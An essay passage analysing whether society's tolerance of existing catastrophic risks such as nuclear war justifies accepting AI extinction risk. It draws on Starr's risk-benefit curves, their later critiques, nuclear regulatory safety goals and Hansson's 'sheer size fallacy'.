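# Why tolerating one catastrophic risk does not license another

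## The argument from accepted risks and what it assumes

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence often compare them with dangers that already exist. A nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity, an engineered virus could start a pandemic, and ordinary life goes on under both threats. Suppose AI poses a danger of about the same size. It then looks inconsistent to live with the old danger and refuse the new one. This inference is the argument from accepted risk. In steps:

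1. Society already accepts risk X.
2. The new risk Y is no larger than X.
3. Therefore Y is acceptable.

X is the precedent, the already accepted risk used for comparison. The argument has some merit. A government that spends heavily against one danger while ignoring a larger one is probably failing to save lives it could have saved, and safety engineers do look to the past for guidance. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how the risk levels people settled on for nuclear energy became a precedent for judging later safety-critical systems. The difficulty is in inferring step 3 from steps 1 and 2.

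How much AI risk to tolerate became a public question in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic and had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had over 150 million views within days (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed Coxon. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* reported Hubinger's estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans as ">10 per cent within the next decade". GDN Online reported that Hubinger was worried about future systems that improve themselves and called the risk from existing models "low".

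Other well-known people had already given similar odds. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction, so these are not all odds of the same event.

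Critics doubted that such numbers mean much. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) used the distinction between risk, where past cases supply a distribution, and uncertainty, where there are no cases to build one from. Gunitsky placed existential threats under uncertainty and took the September percentages to express subjective confidence, while adding that the danger may still be real. If this holds for existential threats in general, it also holds for an all-out nuclear war, and the "no larger than" in step 2 then compares one person's guess with another's.

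### Risk, acceptance and time

Risk is most simply defined as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. *The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) uses the formula R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of the hazard, E (the exposure) is the value of what the hazard could affect, and V is how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. For the September claims, the exposure is at most every human life after some date in the next decade, including all the lives that would otherwise have been lived until the sun burns out. Someone who counts only people now alive will calculate a far smaller risk from the same probability. The size of an extinction risk therefore depends on a moral choice about whom to count.

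*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates catastrophic risks from existential ones. Humanity can recover from a catastrophe, as it did from the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. An existential disaster either eliminates humanity or permanently closes off its potential. Public debate tends to use "catastrophic" for both, which is convenient when an argument compares pandemics with extinction. But comparing risks by expected deaths can hide the difference. A 1% chance that eight billion people die and the certain death of 80 million both come to 80 million expected deaths, but only the first could cause human extinction.

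The argument also blurs the difference between accepted and acceptable risks. An accepted risk is one that a society lives with, whether or not it ever decided to. An acceptable risk is one that a society has good reason to run, given the benefits, the alternatives and who bears the harm. Historians and pollsters can find out which risks a society accepts, but deciding which risks are acceptable takes moral and political judgement, and a society can get that wrong.

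A more technical confusion concerns the period over which risks are compared. Some risks recur every year while a condition lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while the arsenals exist. Others come from a single decision. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes accumulating background risk, or "state" risk, from the one-off "transition" risk of launching superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. A constant yearly probability h accumulates over n years to 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. If, for illustration, nuclear war has a 1% chance each year and one decision about AI has a 10% chance of causing disaster, the AI risk is ten times larger over a single year. The accumulated risk of war overtakes it in the eleventh year and reaches 63% over a century. Step 2 is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the period,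 and advocates can often get the answer they want by choosing it.

### What the argument leaves unsaid

Even with the sizes and the period settled, the conclusion needs four further premises:

- Size is all that matters, so that two equally large risks are equally acceptable.
- Accepting X leaves room for Y as well.
- Society was right to accept X.
- X is the fitting comparison, and not some other risk on which society reached a different verdict.

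Everyday judgements go against the premise that only a risk's size matters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death may be acceptable to a climber who chose the mountain and an outrage to the neighbour of a leaking chemical plant. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls judging a risk by its magnitude alone the sheer size fallacy. The alternatives matter as much as consent does. In *Doom as a bad method not a utopia*, the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet complains that people weigh the benefits of advanced AI against the dangers of the present route to it, when they should compare that route with other routes. In the post's example, someone considering driving at 200 miles an hour should compare that with driving at a normal speed, not just ask whether the journey is worth the danger. Other routes to advanced AI may turn out to be impossible or worse, as the post concedes, but someone has to show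 that.

Society would carry both X and Y, but the argument presents them as alternatives, which makes the premise about room easy to miss. Two independent risks of 1% make a combined risk of 1.99%, and a society that would accept the first might reject the pair. The argument also has no obvious stopping point. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical reader who approves the first atomic bomb test while it is still unclear whether the bomb will ignite the atmosphere, then the first particle accelerator while it might still create a black hole, and who remains open to further cases like these. The 1.99% figure also holds only if accepting Y leaves X unchanged. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) suggests it would not, since on its account AI alters the speed, scale and interaction of existing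 risks. If AI made nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, accepting Y would also increase X.

A risk that society has accepted may still not be acceptable. Most people alive today were born into a world with nuclear weapons, and nobody asked them whether they agreed to the risk. They may tolerate the arsenals because they agree with keeping them, because they are resigned to them, or because no one has found a safe way to get rid of them. If accepting X was a mistake, consistency is no reason to accept Y as well, since it would be just as consistent to refuse Y and start reducing X.

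The argument also depends on the choice of precedent. Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate, but Gunitsky doubts that they fit. Much of the theory of living with nuclear weapons relies on deterrence, which works because each state has cities and people to lose. A misaligned AI system has no territory or population to threaten, so whatever has made nuclear risk bearable may have no counterpart for AI. The choice matters more because society doesn't tolerate risks at one consistent level. Suppose it accepts a large risk, X, and forbids a smaller one, Z. If only size mattered, it could not be right about both. Anyone who argues from X therefore has to explain why X is the precedent and Z the exception, and the three-step version of the argument doesn't explain this.

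### Permitting, forbidding and setting priorities

The three steps use a precedent to permit a new risk. In an undated comment at Human Progress, a reader comes close to doing this. The reader notes that nuclear weapons were dangerous and that biotechnology is dangerous, and asks "whether the possibility of catastrophe justifies halting progress itself". The reader never claims that the risks are equal or that AI's is acceptable, but the precedents suggest that dangerous technology is normal and that those who would stop AI owe a special justification. A related but narrower argument appears in some AI companies' safety policies, which consider marginal risk, the risk that a new system adds to a baseline such as the models already available.

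Bostrom's paper offers a much more developed case for accepting high AI risk, and it too starts from dangers people already live with. Bostrom writes that the choice is not "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". Without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. In a simple model, people now have on average about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence brought medicine that held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If launching it has probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

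Is this the argument from accepted risk? The general form of the model suggests that it isn't. With m₀ and m₁ for the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ for the quality of life before and after, launching is worthwhile when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If superintelligence left both mortality and the quality of life unchanged, no risk would be acceptable under the model, however many people were already dying. If life expectancy rose only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Existing deaths count in Bostrom's reasoning because AI might prevent them, whereas in the argument from accepted risk they would count merely because people tolerate them.

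There are other reasons to treat the 97% with caution. The model covers only people now alive. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that judging the best timing overall would require considering other important factors. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for acceleration and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Cost-benefit analysis also does not always favour speed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise calculates tolerable risk without relying on any precedent, and in one of its scenarios society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

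In September 2026, people who compared AI with other risks mostly did so to argue that the risk from AI was unacceptable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Coxon's post as saying "No other human activity poses this level of danger." In its report on the wider debate, Axios remarked that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and asked readers to picture Boeing's head of safety announcing such odds before takeoff. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (2026), the investment writer Joe Wiggins imagines a new kind of nuclear power that gives the whole world cheap energy but has a 10% chance of killing everyone at some point in the next 50 years. Wiggins thinks most people would hold off. Spread evenly, that risk is about 0.2% a year, while Hubinger's figure for AI, 10% in a decade, is about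 1% a year. Anyone who refuses the imaginary reactor because of the size of its risk therefore has more reason to refuse AI, since the annual risk is about five times as large.

This argument reverses the permitting one: society refuses risk Z, AI is at least as risky as Z, so society should refuse AI. It doesn't need the premise that there is room for another risk, because a risk that is too large alone is still too large when added to others. It does need the other three premises, which are that the size of the risk settles the matter, that society was right to refuse Z, and that Z is the right comparison. Bostrom disputes the last of these. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The patient may sensibly accept the same chance of death that no airline passenger would accept, because the patient is dying anyway and the passenger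 can take another plane. Those who want to forbid AI on the strength of the aircraft comparison therefore have to argue that humanity is more like the passenger, which may be true but doesn't follow from the 10% figure.

Precedents also help to set priorities, and this use of them depends much less on unstated premises. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for a global effort to reduce the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Many leading researchers signed it, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites it as a reason to take their warnings seriously. The statement mentions nuclear war because governments ought to be working on it. It therefore calls for reducing the risks that the permitting argument most often cites as precedents,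 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has found them acceptable.

The comparison still needs to fit, since a poor one can direct effort to the wrong place. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, objects that the 2023 sentence likens AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and prefers nuclear winter as the analogy. But ranking two risks doesn't require deciding whether either is acceptable. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI. His *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) works through the case for giving AI more attention. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The result is the same whether the starting probability is 30% or 1%, because it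 depends on the size of the reduction.

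## The view that accepted risks show how much risk is reasonable

Drivers, manufacturers, insurers, juries and voters reacted to crashes over several decades, and their reactions produced today's level of road risk without anyone choosing it in advance. Defenders of learning from accepted risks think that this level contains information, because the people who shaped it knew what they gained from driving and what they would have to give up to drive more safely. No analyst, on this view, could have collected all of that knowledge. The engineer Chauncey Starr held in his influential 1969 paper, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, that society had reached "acceptable balances" between the benefits of technology and its social costs by trial, error and correction.

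A new technology has no such record. It may be in use across a whole country before its first serious accident, and by then investments and jobs depend on it, which makes correction expensive. Regulators therefore need a standard in advance, and the levels of risk that society settled on for older hazards are an obvious source. Setting safety standards for new technologies this way is called bootstrapping. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), treat it as one of three main ways to decide how safe is safe enough, along with leaving the decision to technical experts and calculating the best option with a formal model. Even Otway and Cohen (1975), who were critical of Starr's results, grant in *Revealed Preferences* that studying past choices has one clear advantage, which is that people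 made them in the real world and not in a laboratory.

The trial-and-error account fits cars better than it fits nuclear war or AI. People correct errors after they happen, and nobody would be left to correct an error that killed everyone.

Bootstrappers can also argue that a regulator who ignores experience would have to invent a standard, which may reflect the latest scare or whatever engineers happen to be able to measure. In *Risk Within Reason*, the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi complain that American regulators may set strict and very expensive emission limits while nobody attends to the sloppy running of nuclear weapons plants. Society then pays too much for health gains that are smaller than they could have been. This argument from consistency is hard to dismiss. Suppose one rule saves lives at $10 million each, and a neglected measure would save them at $1 million each. Moving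 $10 million from the rule to the neglected measure would lose one life and save ten.

Anyone who wants to use experience as a standard still has to derive a number from it. In the 1960s and 1970s, people tried to do this using tables of hazards, statistics on behavior, and regulators' past decisions.

### Many hazards on one scale

To make a risk table, an analyst divides the number of deaths an activity causes by the amount of the activity, in miles, hours or cigarettes, and then works out how much of each activity produces the same small risk. In a list published in 1979, the physicist Richard Wilson used a one-in-a-million chance of death. By his estimates, a person reached that risk by cycling ten miles, spending six minutes in a canoe, smoking 1.4 cigarettes or living within 20 miles of a nuclear power plant for 150 years. The cycling figure implies about one death for every ten million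 miles.

In a catalogue of risks from the same year, Bernard Cohen and I-Sing Lee estimated how many days longer the average person would live if a given cause of death disappeared. The figure was 980 days for cancer and 207 for motor accidents. If nuclear plants supplied all American electricity, the figure for reactor accidents would be 0.02 days (about half an hour) on the government's estimate and two days on an estimate by critics of nuclear power. On this scale, a one-in-a-million risk of immediate death equals an average loss of 21 minutes for a person with 40 years left to live.

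Cohen and Lee thought society's priorities should roughly follow the order of their list, and they complained that radiation got far more attention than its place near the bottom justified. This is reasonable as a point about priorities, and the conclusion holds even given the hundredfold disagreement about reactor accidents, since two days is still very little compared with 980. The tables are also helpful because nearly everyone lacks a feel for a probability like 0.000001.

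But a risk's place in the table doesn't show that anyone finds it acceptable. Cancer and heart disease are both near the top, and governments spend heavily to reduce them. The table also leaves out what people get in return for taking a risk, such as the canoeist's trip.

A further problem is that an average of days lost, like a count of expected deaths, does not distinguish many separate deaths from extinction. Adding AI to Cohen and Lee's list shows this. Evan Hubinger's estimate for AI, rounded down, is 10% in a decade. If that risk is spread evenly over the ten years, the event would take about 35 years from someone with 40 left, so the expected loss is 3.5 years, or nearly 1,300 days. That falls between cancer, at 980 days, and heart disease, at 2,100. The calculation is correct, but it could lead someone to conclude that AI is a danger of a familiar size.

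### Starr's curves

Starr's method took benefits into account. It relied on revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people or societies do rather than what they say. Starr assumed that national accident records were good enough to show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind those patterns would last long enough to be useful for prediction.

For each activity Starr estimated the risk, as deaths per hour of exposure, and the average yearly benefit in dollars to each person involved. Where people chose the activity, as with hunting or skiing, the benefit was roughly what they spent on it. Where they had little choice, as with the electricity supply, it was the activity's estimated contribution to their income. Starr then plotted risk against benefit, with one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones, and drew three tentative conclusions:

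- The risk that people accept rises with about the third power of the benefit. In symbols, R ∝ B³, so an activity that brings twice the benefit may carry eight times the risk.
- The public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones.
- The death rate from disease seems to serve as a psychological yardstick for other risks.

Starr based his yardstick, the risk of death from disease, partly on the history of driving. As more Americans drove, the risk of driving fell, then levelled off slightly below the risk from disease. Because nearly everybody was travelling by car by then, Starr thought this level probably reflected society's true judgement. He also applied the yardstick to the Vietnam War. Assuming that society expected some long-range benefit from the war, he found that its risk to society as a whole was not very different from the average risk from disease.

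If these relationships held, a regulator could estimate the benefit of a new technology, read the matching risk off the curve for involuntary risks and set that as the limit. This would be the strongest possible result for the view that accepted risks show how much risk is reasonable, because it would give regulators a formula for setting limits.

Some readers took Starr to be arguing that accepted risks show how much risk is reasonable. In *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution* (The Washington Post, 1970), the geneticist Joshua Lederberg singled out a calculation about nuclear power. Starr had estimated that conventional electricity was connected with four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station. If a reactor catastrophe caused ten fatal cancers, one catastrophe every two and a half years would match that rate. Lederberg objected that nobody knew whether the fallout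 would cause five cancers or 500, and that the count left out gene mutations and injuries to unborn children. He also thought the two risks belonged to different markets, because householders worried about electrocution can pay for better wiring, while those worried about reactors would have to emigrate, and he wasn't sure where they could go.

Starr, then dean of engineering at UCLA, replied within a week in a letter dated January 1970. He denied having tried to "establish or advocate social value criteria" or to make a case for nuclear power. He said he had aimed to describe the historical balance of benefit and risk, and that his analysis was approximate and exploratory. He had included the reactor calculation to show that owners who want to protect an expensive plant may need it to be safer than public opinion would require.

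Starr, the best-known practitioner of the method, claimed less for it than many of its users did. He was describing which risks people had accepted, and he left open which risks are acceptable. He did blur the difference in his 1969 paper by calling the historical balances "acceptable", and Otway and Cohen understood that he aimed to find criteria for national decisions about large technologies. By 1975 they worried that people had begun to treat the curves as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

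### The same data, fitted again

Otway and Cohen went back to Starr's own data, kept the method, and checked whether the curves came out again. Mostly they didn't.

Part of the evidence for the third power was a comparison of miners' wages with their accident rates. Otway and Cohen pointed out that only part of a miner's wage is payment for danger, since people in safe jobs get paid too. They put the basic wage in coal mining at about $2.00 an hour and subtracted it. The remaining payment for risk rose roughly in a straight line with the accident rate. Suppose, for example, that one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another pays $4.00 and has four times the accident rate. The total wage is 1.6 times higher, and 1.6 cubed is about four, so the data seem to follow a cubic law. But the payment for risk has gone from $0.50 to $2.00, which is also four times higher, so the same data fit a straight line.

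Even a straight-line relationship between danger and wages was doubtful. Smaller coal mines had more accidents than larger ones but generally paid less, so something other than danger was affecting wages. Otway and Cohen also cite work by Connolly and Mazur, who added other kinds of mining and data from several states and found no justification for any general relationship.

The curves for society at large did no better. The best fit to Starr's voluntary activities gave a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve had four points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted a line to the other three, they got a power of about six.

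If a technology's benefit rises tenfold, the accepted risk rises about 63-fold with a power of 1.8, a thousandfold with Starr's third power and a millionfold with a power of six. The thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks also no longer holds as a general rule, because lines with such different slopes cross. With powers of 1.8 and six, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk shrinks by a factor of about 18 each time the benefit doubles. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger mattered to people, but they saw no basis for putting a number on how much.

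The dollar values were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen instead used the total product of the electricity, gas and sanitary services industries and got about $100, even after attributing all of it to electricity. They didn't claim that either figure was right. But under Starr's cubic law, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the accepted risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

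On the disease yardstick, Otway and Cohen noted that while car travel grew about sevenfold, disposable income per person grew about fourfold after inflation. They suggested that people may have driven more because they could afford cars, and that the level of risk may have had little to do with it. They offered this only as a reason not to treat Starr's explanation as established.

Otway and Cohen's exponents deserve no more trust than Starr's. They said that they had too few points to justify fitting curves, and that they had done it only to test the cubic law impartially. The power of six shows how easily the exponent changes, but it shouldn't replace the cubic law as a better one. In 1979 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tried again with 25 activities and technologies. Their plot, which they offered as only one possible assessment, did not reproduce Starr's neat pattern.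 They left handguns and large construction projects out of both fitted lines because neither was clearly voluntary or involuntary.

Better statistics might fix some of this, but accident records would still contain only the risks that people actually ran, whereas people choose according to the risks they think they are running, often on poor information. They may also take a risk for prestige or some other reason that isn't in the records. If a million people buy a product without knowing that it is dangerous, we can infer from the sales figures that they wanted the product, but not how they felt about the danger.

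### Standards from past rulings

Regulators' decisions seem like a better source, because an official who licenses a reactor has at least considered its safety. An analyst estimates the risk that remained in the designs regulators approved and uses that estimate as the benchmark for the next design. In 1976, the Atomic Industrial Forum, an American nuclear industry association, proposed setting reactor standards along these lines.

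The officials who approved the early plants did not know how large a risk they were accepting. In the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), Hossein Nourbakhsh explains that early regulators made cautious assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents, required several layers of protection, and then judged whether a plant posed "undue risk". They did not directly address how safe was safe enough, or quantify the risk they were implicitly accepting. No method for quantifying it existed for the usual type of reactor until the government published its Reactor Safety Study in October 1975, shortly before the Forum made its proposal. Analysts could then calculate the risk of plants already approved, but the officials might not have approved those plants if they had known the result.

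Many in the industry hoped that numerical goals would stabilise regulation and remove requirements that did nothing for safety, according to a technical note that Heitner (1982), an NRC official, sent to a reactor operator. By 1981 the Forum had a more detailed proposal, in which nobody living near a plant should face more than a one-in-100,000 yearly risk of death from it. Operators would have to reduce any risk above that level regardless of cost, but below it they would have to make only those improvements that were cheap enough for the radiation exposure they prevented. Judging by the Reactor Safety Study, existing plants were already about 30 times safer than the Forum's goals required.

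A benchmark that every existing plant passes by a factor of 30 will rarely lead to changes. That may have been the right outcome, because if the plants really were that safe, the money for further safety improvements could have saved more lives elsewhere, as the argument from consistency implies. But the estimates were uncertain, and a study of one plant, Big Rock Point, found a higher probability of a large fuel melt than the Forum's goal of one in 10,000 a year.

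In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC, used a precedent more cautiously. It compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Pollution from a coal plant that generated ten billion kilowatt-hours would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant producing the same amount should cause no more than 10 delayed deaths from cancer, the bottom of the range for coal, with a goal of fewer than two.

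The committee's figures also show how unstable a precedent can be. A million-kilowatt station running at full power takes about 14 months to produce ten billion kilowatt-hours. At Starr's rate of four deaths a year for conventional electricity, that would mean about five deaths, compared with the committee's 10 to 200 for coal. The two estimates don't cover quite the same harms. Still, a regulator who had promised to hold reactors to whatever society accepted from conventional power could have allowed up to 40 times as many deaths in 1980 as in 1969. The limit would have risen because analysts had produced a higher estimate of the harm that older power stations were already doing, without anyone deciding to tolerate more deaths.

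### Consistency without a formula

These failures don't defeat the argument from consistency, which doesn't depend on Starr's curves. It requires only that two decisions treat similar risks differently and that nobody can explain why. But it supports a narrower conclusion than bootstrappers usually want.

Suppose two hazards each kill 100 people a year. Halving the deaths from one would cost $50 million, or $1 million for each life saved in the first year. Halving the deaths from the other would cost $5 billion, or $100 million for each life. A society that wants to save as many lives as it can with its money will start with the hazard that is cheaper to reduce and may leave the other alone. It can consistently accept 50 deaths a year from one and 100 from the other. Zeckhauser and Viscusi want to equalize the cost of saving a life, not the level of risk. A new technology can therefore be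 no more dangerous than an old one and still be too dangerous, if its makers could make it safer at little cost. They often can, since a design is usually cheaper to change before anyone has built it.

The precedent helped the advisory committee to set a limit, but a reactor that met all the limits it proposed would not automatically have been safe enough. The operator would still have had to reduce the risk further wherever that cost less than $1 million for each delayed cancer death avoided, or $5 million for each early death.

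Comparisons also help identify differences in standards that need explaining. Society may tolerate a thousand times more risk from one activity than from another because the people at risk chose the more dangerous one, or because it is very hard to make safer. If no one can find such a reason, at least one of the two standards is probably wrong, although the comparison can't show which.

Fischhoff and colleagues took a position of this kind, concluding that "there is no single all-purpose number" for the risk a society finds acceptable, because the answer depends on the alternatives, values and beliefs that people bring to each decision. But they also urged regulators to coordinate how they manage different hazards, to build "a legacy of dependable precedents". Starr's curves and the early reactor licences show that, to set such precedents, officials would have to know the size of the risk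 when they accepted it and write down their reasons, so that later regulators could tell whether the same reasons applied to a new case.

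## The view that whole options are acceptable or not, and amounts of risk are not

Fischhoff and colleagues held that the risk a society finds acceptable depends on the alternatives. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether an amount of risk is acceptable. In everyday life people choose between courses of action, and the risks come with whatever they choose. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) gives the example of drivers who will run a higher risk to pass a slow car if the gain is worth it, or put off the trip home until well after the bars have closed if waiting is little trouble. Fischhoff suggests avoiding the phrase "acceptable level of risk" and asking which technologies are acceptable, given all their consequences. On this view, people accept or refuse an option, meaning a course of action together with its benefits, risks and other drawbacks, and the right choice depends on their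 other options.

Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, gives the name "sheer size fallacy" to an inference with three lines:

- Society accepts X.
- Y is a smaller risk than X.
- Society should therefore accept Y.

This is the argument from accepted risk, except that Y is now smaller than X rather than just no larger. Hansson thinks the inference still fails, because a comparison of risks can guide a decision directly only when the things compared are alternatives in that decision. In one of his examples, someone tells people to accept exposure to a chemical because lightning is more dangerous. But their choice about the chemical doesn't change their risk from lightning. People deciding about a pesticide need to compare it with other pesticides, or with ways of doing without one. He adds that people live with some large risks because they have no choice, and with others because they value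 the benefits.

The converse sheer size fallacy is to reason that because society does not accept X, and Y is a larger risk than X, society should not accept Y. In *Fallacies of risk*, a blog post that reprints much of Hansson's essay and applies it to climate policy, Curry remarks that such fallacies "cut both ways". In the AI debate, someone who wants to stop AI because no passenger would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing commits the converse fallacy, unless they also compare the benefits of AI and the alternatives to it with those of the flight.

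Fischhoff and colleagues object to bootstrapping on similar grounds, because it passes or fails an option without comparing it with the alternatives. Suppose the benchmark is a yearly risk of one in 100,000, and two factory designs cost the same, one with a risk of one in 200,000 and the other with a risk of one in a million. Both pass, although nobody has a reason to build the more dangerous one. Now suppose the only treatment for a deadly disease carries a risk of one in 1,000. The treatment exceeds the benchmark, so it is rejected and the patients die of the disease. A regulator can avoid the first mistake by demanding further improvements below the benchmark, as the reactor safety committee proposed in 1980. To avoid the second, the regulator must be willing to exceed the benchmark when the alternatives are worse.

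### Two dams

Imagine a town where floods kill ten people in an average year. The council builds a dam that stops the floods but has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of bursting, which would kill 500 residents. On average, the dam saves 20 people and kills one every two years. The engineers looked for a safer site and found none, and the residents voted for the dam knowing these figures.

A developer then proposes to dam a second valley above the town to make a lake for a golf course. This dam would be as likely to burst as the first, and would kill as many people if it did. The residents would gain nothing from it and nobody has asked them. For 2% more, the developer could put the lake in a valley where no one lives.

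The council's dam is defensible because it protects the town from floods, at a risk the town could not avoid. The developer is right that the town already accepts a risk of exactly this size, but the developer's dam is not defensible, because the golf course saves nobody and its risk can be avoided with little sacrifice.

The verdict on the council's dam could also change. If, before construction, someone had found a site above empty land that controlled floods just as well for the same money, the council would have had no good reason to build above the town, even though the probability of a burst there and the number of people it would kill would be unchanged.

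### What equal size can hide

After a court case about vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to decide what level of risk from sources of air pollution was acceptable. It surveyed the health risks society faces and the standards other bodies used, and reported in 1988 that no fixed level was acceptable in all cases. As Fischhoff recounts, the agency listed other factors that might matter, such as whether the harm is reversible, how certain the risk is, whether people take it voluntarily, and what advantages the activity and its alternatives offer.

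In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) describes a thought experiment about taking a large risk for a small benefit. You are in a taxi with your two closest family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which had not yet been released at the time.

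Häggström grants that the cases differ. The taxi passengers know the probability, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. The taxi driver risks four lives to save five minutes, while the model could do a great deal of good and, if it went rogue, might kill eight billion people. The driver also at least asks for permission. Häggström thinks these differences oblige Altman to show more restraint than the driver. That seems right about permission and the unknown probability, but the difference in stakes is less clear, because the benefit grows along with the harm. A passenger bleeding to death on the way to hospital might well tell the driver to jump.

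Benefits can also be harder to measure than risks. When scientists disagreed over whether to experiment with H5N1 influenza, the US government sponsored an independent evaluation that quantified the risks but only described the benefits. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes pricing the risk, through a central assessment or compulsory liability insurance, and adding that price to the cost of the research. Funders would then have to decide whether the work was worth the full amount. Insurance works less well for this as the possible harm grows, and no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

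Consent matters too, which is why even Starr plotted voluntary risks on a separate curve. Suppose a regulator limits the lifetime risk at a plant's boundary to one in a million. Fischhoff points out that such a limit applies equally to a middle-aged worker who lives by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute, and to a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant opened next door.

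Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, though. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that you could then forbid your neighbours to drive in your town, and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal, resulting in "a society of stalemates". Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. This protects the child without letting anyone veto things that benefit them. Taken literally, the rule would still let one person who lost out and was not compensated block a technology that helped millions, and Fischhoff allows compromises to make it workable.

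Who bears a risk can matter even when the options differ greatly in expected deaths. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas leads to ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. Many people would think that avoiding this unfairness does not justify about nine more expected deaths. But if each neighbour's risk were nine in 100,000, both options would have 0.9 expected deaths, and few managers would think it acceptable to choose between them by tossing a coin.

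*Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) states the same concern as a rule about justification. Anyone who imposes a risk on a person, called Ms Smith in the example, must justify exposing her to it, which in all but exceptional cases means showing that the exposure is in her own interest. It isn't enough to show that the risk is acceptable as such, or that total benefits exceed total risks. The golf developer could not show that exposure to the risk was in the interest of anyone in the town.

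Irreversible harms weaken the case for measuring risks by expected deaths. People usually defend that measure by saying it works in the long run. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Hansson points out that chance doesn't even out in this way for a nuclear war. Later gains can make up for a loss from a risk taken on a car part, but not for a society's extinction.

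Two risks can also look equal because someone has assigned them the same number. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, contrasts a roulette player, who can calculate the odds, with an explorer entering an unknown jungle, who can only guess at the danger from tigers and may meet species nobody has heard of. Hansson thinks decisions about new technologies are more like the jungle, and that risk analysts too often treat them like roulette. Even simple calculations can mislead. If each of two safety valves has a one-in-500 chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail seems to be one in 250,000, but it might be far higher because poor maintenance or a fire could disable both.

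Past experience of a hazard can help people judge that same hazard. Physicists once worried that a powerful new accelerator might create a form of matter that would swallow the Earth. They set the fear aside because particles from space had been hitting the planet at the same or higher energies all along. They concluded that the danger was negligible without having to decide how much danger people should tolerate, so this was not an argument from accepted risk. Living with nuclear weapons can't reassure people about AI in the same way, because surviving one hazard is not evidence about a different one.

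### How improbable a disaster must be

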